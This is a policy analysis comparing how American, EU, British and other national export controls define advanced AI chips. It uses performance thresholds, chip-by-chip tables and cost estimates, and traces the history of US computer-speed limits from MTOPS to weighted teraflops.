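BIS expected the 2025 rule to produce 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, which would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems very low for work that includes a 21-question investigation of a customer. The estimate also leaves out waiting time. A designer that misses its production slot at a foundry may lose months, and a small company with one product has no other income in the meantime.

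Even if the true burden were a hundred times BIS's estimate, 38,500 hours would be small compared with 2 million diverted dies. The 2025 rule looks worthwhile on that comparison, because most designers could overcome the presumption with a data sheet or a packaging company's attestation. The amount of evasion the rule prevented is harder to measure, because Huawei now relies heavily on the Chinese foundry SMIC and any count leaves out front companies that BIS never discovers.

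The case for the November changes is weaker. They add protection mainly against companies that both hide their Chinese ownership and keep their designs below the transistor limit, but they burden every unapproved designer in the affected countries. The size of that burden will depend on how quickly BIS approves applicants. In April 2026, BIS expected the extended deadline to bring 75 more requests for its opinion and only 20 more approved designers.

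## Matching the definition to other countries' lists

If only the United States required a license for a product that Japanese and Dutch companies also made, Chinese buyers would order it from those companies instead, so American companies would lose the sales and China would still get the product. For this reason, the 2018 law behind the EAR describes multilateral export controls as the most effective kind. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) cites the law to justify aligning American definitions with those of other countries.

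This problem affects accelerators less, because the foreign direct product rule lets BIS regulate most advanced chips that foreign foundries make. But customs officers enforce their own country's laws. If a server is on the American list but not the European Union's, a Dutch officer usually has no license requirement to enforce, and BIS has to learn about the shipment some other way.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

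Governments negotiate most of their shared definitions for dual-use electronics in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most EU members. China and Taiwan do not belong to it. The arrangement replaced COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and Russia joined the new group. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that COCOM's 17 members began negotiating its successor in 1993, when Western governments wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology.

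Members propose changes to the list, which pass only if every member agrees at the annual plenary meeting. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides which licenses to grant. BIS's account of one such round, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), shows how gradual the process is. BIS revised 50 ECCNs, but many edits only moved definitions or replaced quotation marks. Among the more substantial changes, a new control on blanks for the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking was expected to produce seven more license applications a year. The United States adopted the December 2017 decisions in October 2018.

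The Wassenaar Arrangement needs unanimity to change its control lists, which has been a serious obstacle since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, a Russian veto blocked several additions, so a growing number of states and the EU adopted them on their own. Members can still agree on smaller matters. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) confirms that they updated the lists again in December 2025.

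### What the common list covers

The EU copies Wassenaar's entries into its own dual-use list under similar codes, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) is a convenient guide to them. The chip entry, 3A001, covers chips with features such as radiation resistance, tolerance of extreme temperatures and fast conversion of analog signals. It also includes a much older rule for foundries that don't know what a chip is for. If the manufacturer doesn't know a custom chip's function, or the control status of the equipment it will go into, the chip is controlled when it has more than 1,500 terminals, runs above 3 gigahertz or has very fast logic gates.

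One paragraph of 3A001 reads, in full, "Neural network integrated circuits". It has no threshold or definition, so now that the technology is common, a literal reader could apply it to every AI accelerator and many phone processors. Governments evidently did not read it that way, because Nvidia was selling the A100 freely in China while the American list had the same phrase.

The computer entry, 4A003, sets a limit of 70 weighted teraflops of adjusted peak performance. A server with eight H100s or eight H200s exceeds it. Eight Blackwell Ultras total less than 10 weighted teraflops because of their low 64-bit speed, although each is nearly four times as fast as an H200 by TPP. The calculation leaves out processors connected only by a local area network, so a large AI cluster does not count as one computer.

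The American entry 3A090 goes well beyond Wassenaar's entries, which have no TPP threshold, no performance density test and no control on HBM as such. In November 2026 the EU still kept its AI chip control outside the Wassenaar-based entries, which suggests that Wassenaar members had not agreed on an AI chip control.

### The European Union's 500 series

Before November 2025, an EU country that wanted to control an item Russia had blocked could add it to a national list. The Netherlands, Spain and France all had such lists. EU law lets other members require authorization for the same item, but they don't have to, so an exporter could need a license in one member state but not in another. A Commission presentation, *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, calls this a risk of a "patchwork" of controls. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains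 the EU rule and reports that the Commission publishes a compilation to help members use it, most recently in July 2026.

The Commission responded by adding the blocked items to the common list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that this was the first time the list had included emerging technologies without agreement in the multilateral groups. The legal basis was a commitment that all member states had accepted by May 2025. The last three digits of each new code start with 5, as in 3A501, so exporters can tell the new entries from Wassenaar's.

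Paragraph 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and 4A507 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain such a chip. The regulation took effect on November 15, 2025, and applies directly in every member state, so the Netherlands did not need to pass its own version.

The European entry uses the same TPP formula as the American one, including the rules on bit length, dense operations and adding up processing units. It is otherwise simpler, with one threshold and no performance density test, lower tier or exclusion for consumer chips. This makes it easier to apply but also easier to avoid, because a designer could split a 10,000 TPP chip into two chips of 5,000, neither of which would need an EU license.

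The text also contains an arithmetic mistake in its example, which gives 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits as ways to reach 6,000 TPP. The first is right, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, the American threshold. The drafters probably adapted an American example and forgot to change the second figure to 375. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it is above the threshold according to the example but below it according to the formula. The formula should prevail, but the Commission ought to correct the example.

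For programmable chips, the EU has a test that is easier to apply than TPP. Entry 3A502.i covers boards and equipment whose programmable chips together have at least 1.8 million inputs to their lookup tables, the small blocks that a user configures to perform logic. A board with two chips, each with 150,000 six-input tables, has exactly 1.8 million. An exporter can calculate this total from the chips' specifications without guessing the fastest circuit a customer might build.

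The EU also has a general rule for products that no entry names. Exporters should not get around the controls by putting a controlled component inside another product, if the component is the product's "principal element" and a buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials consider quantity, value and know-how. The rule probably wouldn't apply to a hospital scanner containing one H200, but it probably would apply to a box of eight sold as a video analysis appliance. Applying the rule requires judgment, but it can cover a product that could fall outside the American computer entry.

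The EU revised the list again on November 20, 2026. According to the software company AEB's *Check your material master*, the update expanded the range of chips in 3A501 and changed some control parameters elsewhere. AEB does not report a new TPP threshold, but an exporter with a chip whose TPP is near 6,000 should check the 2026 text. The comparisons below use the 2025 figures.

### The United Kingdom's two definitions

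Britain introduced an AI chip control in April 2024, before the EU. *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* covered chips only if they had both a TPP of at least 6,000 and a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, excluding connections to working memory. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) later described the entry as aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training". That aim makes a connection test understandable, but Britain adopted the test six months after BIS had abandoned the same one because of the A800 and H800. The H800 was outside the British control because its total transfer rate across all connections was about 528 gigabytes per second.

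The British text also used the name "total processing performance" (TPP) for a different calculation from the American one. It used the bit length of the longest input or output of an operation, while the current American formula uses only the inputs to the multiplication. If an A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers and produces a 32-bit result, its TPP is 4,992 under the American formula but 9,984 under a literal reading of the British rule. An exporter who copied the American figure could therefore have applied the British rule incorrectly.

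| Chip | TPP by the American and EU formula | United States 3A090 | British entry of April 2024 | EU 3A501.a.16 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 1,936 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Yes | Depends on the bit length | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,285 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,824 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

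The government amended the entry's parameters in May 2025, then replaced the entry with the EU's 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 on December 16, 2025. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland, so separate British definitions had left companies with two sets of rules within the UK. The rules can differ again whenever the EU updates its list, because Great Britain has to change its own law to match.

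The switch may have benefited analog AI chips. The 2024 text explicitly covered analog circuits, including ones that calculate with light, and gave a method for rating them. The EU paragraph counts only digital processing units, so a fast analog AI chip would fall outside it unless officials decided that it was a "neural network integrated circuit".

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

As Wassenaar members, Japan and South Korea have committed to controlling everything on the common list, including computers above the adjusted peak performance limit. It is less clear whether either has a counterpart to the EU's 6,000 TPP test. Japan's best-known recent addition, in July 2023, covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment rather than finished accelerators. An exporter in either country has to check for national additions, because Wassenaar membership does not require a control on AI chips.

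Taiwan has long based its list of strategic high-tech commodities on the EU's dual-use list. The European chip entry can therefore become part of Taiwanese law without agreement at Wassenaar, but only when Taiwan adopts the edition that contains it. Taiwan's choice matters more than most countries' because its factories make so many accelerators. A Taiwanese threshold of 6,000 TPP would cover the H200 but not the L4, although both would remain subject to the American rules.

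### The American exception for equivalent controls

In September 2024 BIS added worldwide license requirements for several quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items. To reward countries that control the same items, it also created a license exception for exports to them, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). BIS put most of these items in a new series of codes with a 9 in the middle. Quantum computers, for example, are in 4A906 on the American list and 4A506 on the European one.

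BIS judges equivalence item by item. A partner's technical parameters must "substantially align" with the American ones, and BIS lists the qualifying countries and items in a table on its website. A country that controls quantum computers but not a particular etching machine can therefore qualify only for the quantum computers.

BIS compares the text of the controls. It does not say that a partner must refuse the same license applications or inspect as many shipments, so a government could copy the parameters and still approve nearly every sale. The word "substantially" also lets BIS decide how large a difference is acceptable. This flexibility is useful because national lists rarely match word for word, but a government drafting a new control cannot be sure in advance that it will qualify.

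The exception did not cover 3A090 or 4A090 when BIS created it. If BIS extended it to AI chips, the European entry would be a difficult case. Its formula matches the American one, but its threshold is 25 percent higher and it lacks the density test that brings smaller chips such as the L4 under American control. The question is not very urgent, because most sales of advanced chips to ordinary European buyers do not need an American license anyway.

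### China's definitions

China has defined advanced chips for a different purpose. On October 9, 2025, its Ministry of Commerce announced controls on rare earths, metals with many uses in electronics, and on some foreign products containing them. It said it would review applications case by case if the end use was developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. It would do the same for equipment and materials for making those chips, and for AI research with potential military uses.

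These thresholds determine how officials review an application to export rare earths, but they do not put the chips themselves on a control list. The logic threshold would include the H200, but also almost any recent phone processor. The memory threshold fits flash memory, which has hundreds of layers. It is twice the 128-layer threshold in BIS's controls on equipment for Chinese flash factories. HBM would apparently fall outside it, since a stack has only about 8 to 16 memory dies.

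After a trade truce with the United States, China suspended the October measures, and the definitions in them, from November 7, 2025, until November 10, 2026. That date has passed, so whether the definitions are in force now depends on whether the ministry extended the suspension. A supplier to a chip factory should confirm this before shipping.

### An H200 server in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company exports a general-purpose server that has eight H200s and does not encrypt data. The table shows how the server's classification and license requirements change if it ships from the United States, the Netherlands or Great Britain to an ordinary commercial buyer in Germany or Malaysia that has no Chinese parent, or to a Chinese company in China.

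| Shipped from | Entry | To Germany | To Malaysia | To China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4A003.z | No license | American license, unless the exemption for American-owned buyers applies | American license, with case-by-case review if the sale meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Netherlands | 4A003 and 4A507 | No export license, because the sale is within the EU | Dutch license, and an American one unless exempt | Dutch and American licenses |
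| Great Britain | 4A003 and 4A507 | British license | British license, and an American one unless exempt | British and American licenses |

For a shipment to Germany, only a Dutch seller has less paperwork than the American company, because the EAR's requirement depends on the destination and the buyer, while European controls apply to exports to every country outside the EU. The British company may be able to use an open license, which covers many shipments without separate applications. Britain consolidated its dual-use open licenses in June 2026, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* reports that officials expect this to save more than 500 individual applications a year. The seller still has to confirm that the license covers the server's control-list entries and its destination.

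The rules differ more for sales to China. The United States reviews license applications case by case only for exports from its own territory, so it would apply a presumption of denial to the Dutch and British companies for the same server. A license from their own government would not change this, because each government decides separately.

The result changes again if the server contains eight L40s. Each has a TPP of 2,896, so the server is a 4A090.b computer in the United States but falls outside both 4A003 and 4A507 in Europe. A Dutch company would still need an American license to send it to China but would not normally need a Dutch one. A customs officer in Rotterdam who checked the server against the EU list would therefore have no reason to stop it.

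## Measuring what a definition catches and what it costs

Before a rule takes effect, a drafter can find differences like the one over the L40 server by applying each definition to the same list of real products. The drafter also has to decide beforehand which products the rule should catch. Otherwise the number of products caught shows how broad a definition is, but not whether it covers the right ones.

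### Three tests on one list of chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data center processors released from 2007 to 2025. They took most specifications from Nvidia's documents, filled gaps from online hardware databases and inferred some figures for the newest chips. They calculated each chip's TPP and performance density, and used the speed of its NVLink connections for the 2022 test. No chip released before 2019 met either the 2022 thresholds or the current ones, but most chips from 2020 onward met at least one set.

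They attribute the current thresholds to the AI Diffusion Rule, but those thresholds are older and did not lapse when BIS rescinded it.

The study plots these results without giving totals. The count below uses Nvidia's published specifications for 22 of the study's models from 2020 onward. It omits boards known only by internal codes, versions for particular customers, and cards that combine one of the other chips with a network processor.

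Suppose the aim is to catch chips at least as good as the A100, whose figures the 2022 thresholds closely matched. For training, a chip would have to perform at least 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and 12 of the 22 chip models do. For running an AI model for one user, it would have to match the 80-gigabyte A100's memory bandwidth of about 2,000 gigabytes per second, and 11 of the 22 do.

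| Test | Models it catches | Fast training chips it misses | Slower chips it catches | Chips with fast memory it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8 | 4 (A800, H800, L40S, RTX PRO 6000) | 0 | 3 (A800, H800, H20) |
| October 2023 | 16 | 0 | 4 (A30, A40, L4, L40) | 1 (H20) |
| January 2026 ceilings | 3 (B100, B200, B300) | 9 | 0 | 8 |

The 2023 test catches every fast training chip, but it also catches four slower ones. Including those four may not be a mistake, because a buyer can combine slower chips. The 2023 test is also much better than the 2022 test at catching chips with fast memory, even though it doesn't measure memory, because most of those chips also have high TPP. The exception is the H20, which has fast memory but low TPP.

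The January 2026 ceilings determine which of the 16 controlled models face a presumption of denial when an American exporter applies to sell them to China. Three do, and the other 13 could qualify for case-by-case review on speed alone. One of the 13, the H800, would presumably still fail the condition that shipments to China not exceed half of American shipments, because Nvidia made it for China.

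A count of the chips a definition covers can be sensitive to small errors in the data, as the A10 shows. It has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of about 628 square millimeters, so its performance density is 3.18, just under the 3.2 threshold for 3A090.b. If the die were 4 square millimeters smaller, the A10 would be over the threshold. A chip just below a threshold is evidence of avoidance only if its designers could have known where the threshold would be, and Nvidia launched the A10 in 2021, before these thresholds existed.

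A count of models also gives an obscure product the same weight as the H100. Weighting by sales would fix that, but Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model. A test that uses only Nvidia data center processors also misses most over-inclusion. S. 321 would cover all 22 models on the list, but it would also cover the memory in a cash register, which the list leaves out. A fuller test would add phone processors, gaming cards, network switches and other companies' accelerators.

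### How far behind the permitted chips are

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compare the best chip available in the United States with the best one China could buy. They list the B300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 56,000. That is 23.6 times the H20's 2,368, the gap they report, and 3.54 times the H200's 15,824. The fastest version of Blackwell Ultra reaches about 60,000.

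The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The rows below for TPP and TPP per dollar are the study's own results, and the other two follow from its figures for the B300.

| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 15.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |

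The TPP gap is larger than the 16-bit gap because the B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit speed. The price comparison is the least certain because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, and the researchers could find prices for only 68 of the 102.

The study also finds a gap of 3.54 times under the October 2022 test, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. That figure compares a 2022 rule with a 2025 chip. When Nvidia introduced the H800 in 2023, it had the same TPP as the H100, the company's best chip at the time, so there was no gap. Anyone who uses such a ratio to judge a rule should give the date of both chips.

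The researchers acknowledge other limits. They use peak speeds, and they assume that the controls work and that no company outside the controls' reach sells a comparable chip. Their ratios apply to single chips, not to China's total computing power.

### Measuring the cost

BIS estimates the paperwork each rule will create. For the January 2026 review policy, it expected 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work. At BIS's own figure of 29.7 minutes per application, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours. Neither total includes much of the expense, such as laboratory testing or the 25 percent tariff on foreign-made chips, which is $10,000 on a chip valued at $40,000.

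The number of applications can rise even as policy becomes less restrictive, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. BIS expected more applications in 2026 because it was relaxing its policy. A near-total ban could produce almost no applications while stopping billions of dollars in trade.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the chip rules in a December 2024 report. Companies told the office that the rules were hard to understand and described the work needed to comply. The office also recorded BIS's efforts to help, such as publishing answers to common questions. Interviews like these can show a drafter which wording causes trouble, but they are a weak basis for estimating total cost.

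Company filings give better figures for lost business. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ended April 27, 2025, before the new license requirement took effect. It then recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. AMD's charge for its MI308 was about $800 million.

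Adding these numbers together would overstate the damage, because the charge covers the cost of some of the same chips that appear in the lost sales. Nvidia also recovered a little of the money in the next quarter, when it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge. Part of the loss came from the lack of warning, since with a year's notice of the same limit Nvidia would still have lost sales but would have had much less unsold stock.

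Economists can estimate wider effects with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price that market movements would predict. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers lost about 2.5 percent of their market value on average, or $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue also fell, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the Chinese customers with others elsewhere. Most of the controls in the study restricted sales to named buyers, so the results are better evidence about the effects of losing a customer than about the effects of a threshold for chips.

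A similar study of the H20 requirement would be difficult. Nvidia's shares fell about 7 percent on April 16, 2025, the day after the company disclosed the requirement, but the Nasdaq Composite also fell about 3 percent that day amid worries about tariffs. The 4-point difference is a rough estimate of the requirement's effect on one company on one day, and it includes investors' guesses about what the government would do next.

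### Revenue and allied support

The filings support the case for narrow thresholds. A definition that covered the H20 from the start would have prevented $4.6 billion in sales in a single quarter, and Nvidia can spend such revenue on designing better chips. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the center-right policy institute American Action Forum, adds that when American controls are stricter than other countries', foreign companies can supply the buyers that American companies can't.

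Allied governments may also find a narrow definition easier to accept. The EU adopted the American TPP formula with a higher threshold and without the density test, so European governments accepted a numerical definition but wanted a narrower one. The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule is less direct evidence. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and American partners, but those partners objected to a system for rationing chips among countries, not to how the rule described a chip.

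Supporters of broader controls dispute the value of revenue from China. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee that market share in China is the wrong measure of success. American chips help Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones abroad. He pointed out that China came to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries without comparable American controls, so continuing to sell it chips might not stop it from developing its own.

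The worldwide figures give some support to Feith's side. According to American Action Forum, Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips made up 96 percent of global AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. After three years of controls, American designers had not lost the world market. They may still have lost a good deal of business in China, which the worldwide share does not measure.

### Chips just below the line

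Nvidia has repeatedly sold products that narrowly avoid a published limit, including the A800, the H20 and the RTX 4090 D. Critics of narrow thresholds see these products as proof that the approach fails. The size of the Chinese market gives Nvidia good reason to continue. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites an estimate that China's market for gaming hardware alone was worth about $33 billion at the end of 2023.

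A manufacturer that makes a slower chip to comply with a limit is doing what the limit requires, so the more important measure is how much useful performance the chip lost. By this standard, the 2022 definition failed for both training and running models, because the A800 lost only link speed. The 2023 definition failed mainly for running models, because the H20 lost most of its arithmetic speed but no memory bandwidth.

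A lower TPP threshold would not have solved the H20 problem. If BIS had set the limit at 1,200, Nvidia could have halved the H20's arithmetic speed again and kept its memory, and the chip could still have generated up to 57 tokens per second for one user with the 70-gigabyte model. The lower threshold would have caught many more ordinary products and still missed a chip that was good at running models. A bandwidth limit, like the one the government reportedly set in April 2025, covers that chip directly.

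The Notified Advanced Computing exception lets officials examine near misses before they ship, without requiring a license for each one. But it covers only chips already in 3A090, so BIS received no such notices for the H20.

### Tencent's H20s and efficient software

Gupta, Walker and Reddie, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, make the more radical objection that any threshold based on hardware will fail, because better software lets Chinese companies train leading models on permitted chips. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024, which performed well against the leading open models of the time. Tencent said in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s.

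The researchers checked what they could against the training code that Tencent published. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation. It also turned on a direct chip-to-chip data transfer feature that Nvidia reserves for data center products. These clues rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but they fit an A100 or H100 as well as an H20. The claim about H20s therefore rests on Tencent's statement. Code settings are also weaker evidence of what a company used for its main training run, because they show only which hardware a program can use.

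Gupta and colleagues describe how Tencent got more from its hardware. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each token. The code does much of its arithmetic at 16 bits instead of 32, which can make training up to 2.5 times faster on an A100. It also divides the model's weights and other training data among many chips, so no chip has to hold all of it.

All these methods are improvements, but American companies also use them, on faster chips. The paper does not report how many H20s Tencent used or how long the training took, so it can't show that software made up for the slower hardware. It also describes the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's dense 16-bit speed is 15 percent of the H100's.

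A simpler explanation, suggested by a rough calculation, is that a rich company could train Hunyuan-Large on H20s by buying more of them or waiting longer. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active weights, and Tencent reported using about 7 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 trillion trillion operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would need about 43 days and 10,000 H100s about 6. The H20s might do a little better, because their memory and links are fast relative to their arithmetic speed. The threshold raised Tencent's costs but didn't make the project impossible.

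Later evidence suggests that those costs matter. Feith reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. He also cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the 6.89 million expected from American companies. Feith favors stricter controls and chose his evidence accordingly, but Del Sozzo and colleagues, who are much more skeptical of controls, cite similar figures. They put Huawei's capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and a projected 2.2 percent in 2027.

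Software could still reduce the effect of the controls over time. American Action Forum sees DeepSeek's models as a sign that technical adaptation can offset limited computing power, and notes that Cold War controls delayed Soviet-bloc acquisitions without preventing them. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to Britain's failure to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the Industrial Revolution. These examples give good reason to expect that controls will delay access rather than permanently prevent it. They do not justify abandoning thresholds, because a delay of a few years may matter a lot when AI is improving quickly.

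Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the government identify the most harmful uses of AI, create regularly updated tests for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well the models do on those tests. This would be useful even to someone who rejects their conclusion, because BIS could use the results to check whether a chip just below its threshold is weak enough for the control to achieve its purpose.

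### Access that wider wording would not stop

Much of the evidence that Chinese companies have advanced chips concerns products that the definition already covers. Gupta and colleagues report that Tencent acknowledged using A100s for one model, and that a related research team used eight H100s for another. 3A090 has covered both chips since it was created. The Tencent researchers might have used A100s that the company bought before the rule, or rented either chip abroad. A lower threshold would have made no difference in either case.

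| Route to computing power | Example | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip below the threshold | H20 before April 2025 | A better definition |
| Stockpiling | A100s bought before October 2022 | Less warning before a rule takes effect |
| Foreign subsidiary | Chinese-owned companies buying Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia | A clear license requirement |
| Renting | iFlytek and SenseTime using A100s through a cloud company | A control on use, such as section 744.24 |
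| Approved sale | Licensed H200s | A stricter review policy |
| Smuggling | H100s shipped through a third country | Inspections, tracking and prosecution |

Purchases through foreign subsidiaries are a good example of a control failing for reasons other than its definition. According to Feith, Chinese companies had apparently used the confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule to buy advanced chips this way for months, even though 3A090 clearly covered Blackwell chips throughout.

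Smuggling is probably the largest illegal route. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The range is wide because everyone involved tries to hide the sales, which makes them hard to count. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

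These figures allow a rough comparison between a gap in the definition and a gap in enforcement. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about 1 million H20s in China in 2024. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, while 660,000 smuggled H100s would have about 10.4 billion. By this measure, the smuggled chips provided more than four times as much training capacity as a year of legal H20 sales. But the H20s would have more total memory bandwidth, at about 4 billion gigabytes per second compared with 2.2 billion for the H100s. The lack of a bandwidth limit may therefore have mattered more than smuggling for running models, at least for one user at a time, while better enforcement would have done more to limit training.

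A broader definition could make enforcement harder. American Action Forum reports that officials lack the means to track AI chips at scale, and each product added to the list gives them more shipments to check. The Chip Security Act, a bill approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, instead calls for stronger tracking and safeguards for advanced chips and would require companies to report suspected misuse. The bill would not restrict new chips designed, like the H20, to fall outside the definition, but it could help officials find chips that are already illegal to ship, such as the H100.

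## Keeping the definition current

BIS set its main limit for AI chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 in October 2022 and has not raised it since. Over the same period, the TPP of Nvidia's fastest accelerator rose from 15,824 to about 60,000. Computer speeds also rose past US export limits from the early 1990s onward. The United States raised those limits more than a dozen times and had to replace its measure of speed.

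### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

From 1991 to 2006, American rules rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), describes the calculation. The exporter worked out each arithmetic unit's speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers, and combined the results.

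The details of the calculation were awkward. If a unit handled only whole numbers, its rate was a third of the additions it could do per second. That rate was multiplied by a length adjustment of 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96), which is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones. A unit that could add a billion 32-bit whole numbers per second therefore scored 1,000 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 222 MTOPS.

*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why BIS dropped this measure. Cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions that work on short numbers, and counting these could double a computer's score even though they made it no better at scientific work. The formula also underrated vector supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers at once and mattered more for national security. According to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*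 (2006), some calculations required confidential design details, and even experts had trouble agreeing on the answer.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, excludes calculations on short numbers and gives vector processors three times the weight of others. In one of the guide's examples, an AMD Opteron core runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3, the weight for non-vector processors, gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. The exporter can calculate this from a public data sheet.

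Even this simpler formula was hard to introduce. BIS corrected four errors in the rule eight days after publishing it, and issued more corrections in March and June 2007.

BIS still uses adjusted peak performance for computers in 4A003, and in 2022 it added a separate measure for AI chips. The three formulas treat short numbers differently. A 16-bit operation counted as half a 64-bit operation under composite theoretical performance, counts as nothing under adjusted peak performance, and counts as a quarter under TPP. Ignoring short numbers was an improvement in 2006, when processors used them mostly for video and sound. It became a serious gap once AI developers began to train models with them, and raising or lowering the limit could not have fixed it.

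*Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) argues that these repeated changes come from counting operations at all. It proposes measuring how much information, in bits, a calculation carries from its inputs to its outputs. In simple cases the result is close to TPP, but a value known in advance to be zero would add nothing. The exact figure can be difficult to calculate, which was also one of the main complaints about MTOPS.

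### How fast the limits rose

The table shows the limits that mattered most for China. The figures from 1996 to early 2000 are for civilian buyers, because military buyers had a lower limit until October 2000.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| Before February 1994 | 195 MTOPS (definition of a supercomputer) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (definition of a supercomputer) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
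| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops |
| 2012 | 3 weighted teraflops |
| 2014 | 8 weighted teraflops |
| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops |
| 2017 | 16 weighted teraflops |
| 2018 | 29 weighted teraflops |
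| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months on average. The government left it at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, then doubled it roughly every seven months to catch up. Under the newer measure, the limit rose 93-fold in 17 years, doubling about every 2.6 years.

If BIS had raised the 4,800 TPP limit at the slower of those two long-run rates since October 2022, the limit would now be about 14,400, just below the H100's TPP. At the faster rate it would be about 46,000, which would exempt Nvidia's B200.

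Even the later increases did not always last. In *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), BIS explained that governments raised the limit from 29 to 70 because large database servers were approaching the old limit, and that they expected the new one to allow for a few years' growth. But servers with eight H100s, which score at least 161, were already on sale when the new limit took effect in March 2023. The governments had planned for faster central processors and paid too little attention to accelerators.

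The higher limits greatly reduced the number of licenses. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the number of computer licenses at 395 in a year before the 1996 change took full effect. A Senate subcommittee heard in 1998 that the number had fallen by almost 90 percent. In fiscal 2005, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved 13 license applications for computers in 4A003, worth $4.4 million in total.

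The change helped exporters, but the computers it freed from control still had military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cites a government-sponsored study that identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines in the newly freed range, between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. An old computer can still do the military work it did when it was new, so faster products on the market are not enough reason to raise a limit. This supports BIS's decision to leave the 4,800 limit unchanged for now, since an A100 is still useful for training models.

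### Clusters of ordinary processors

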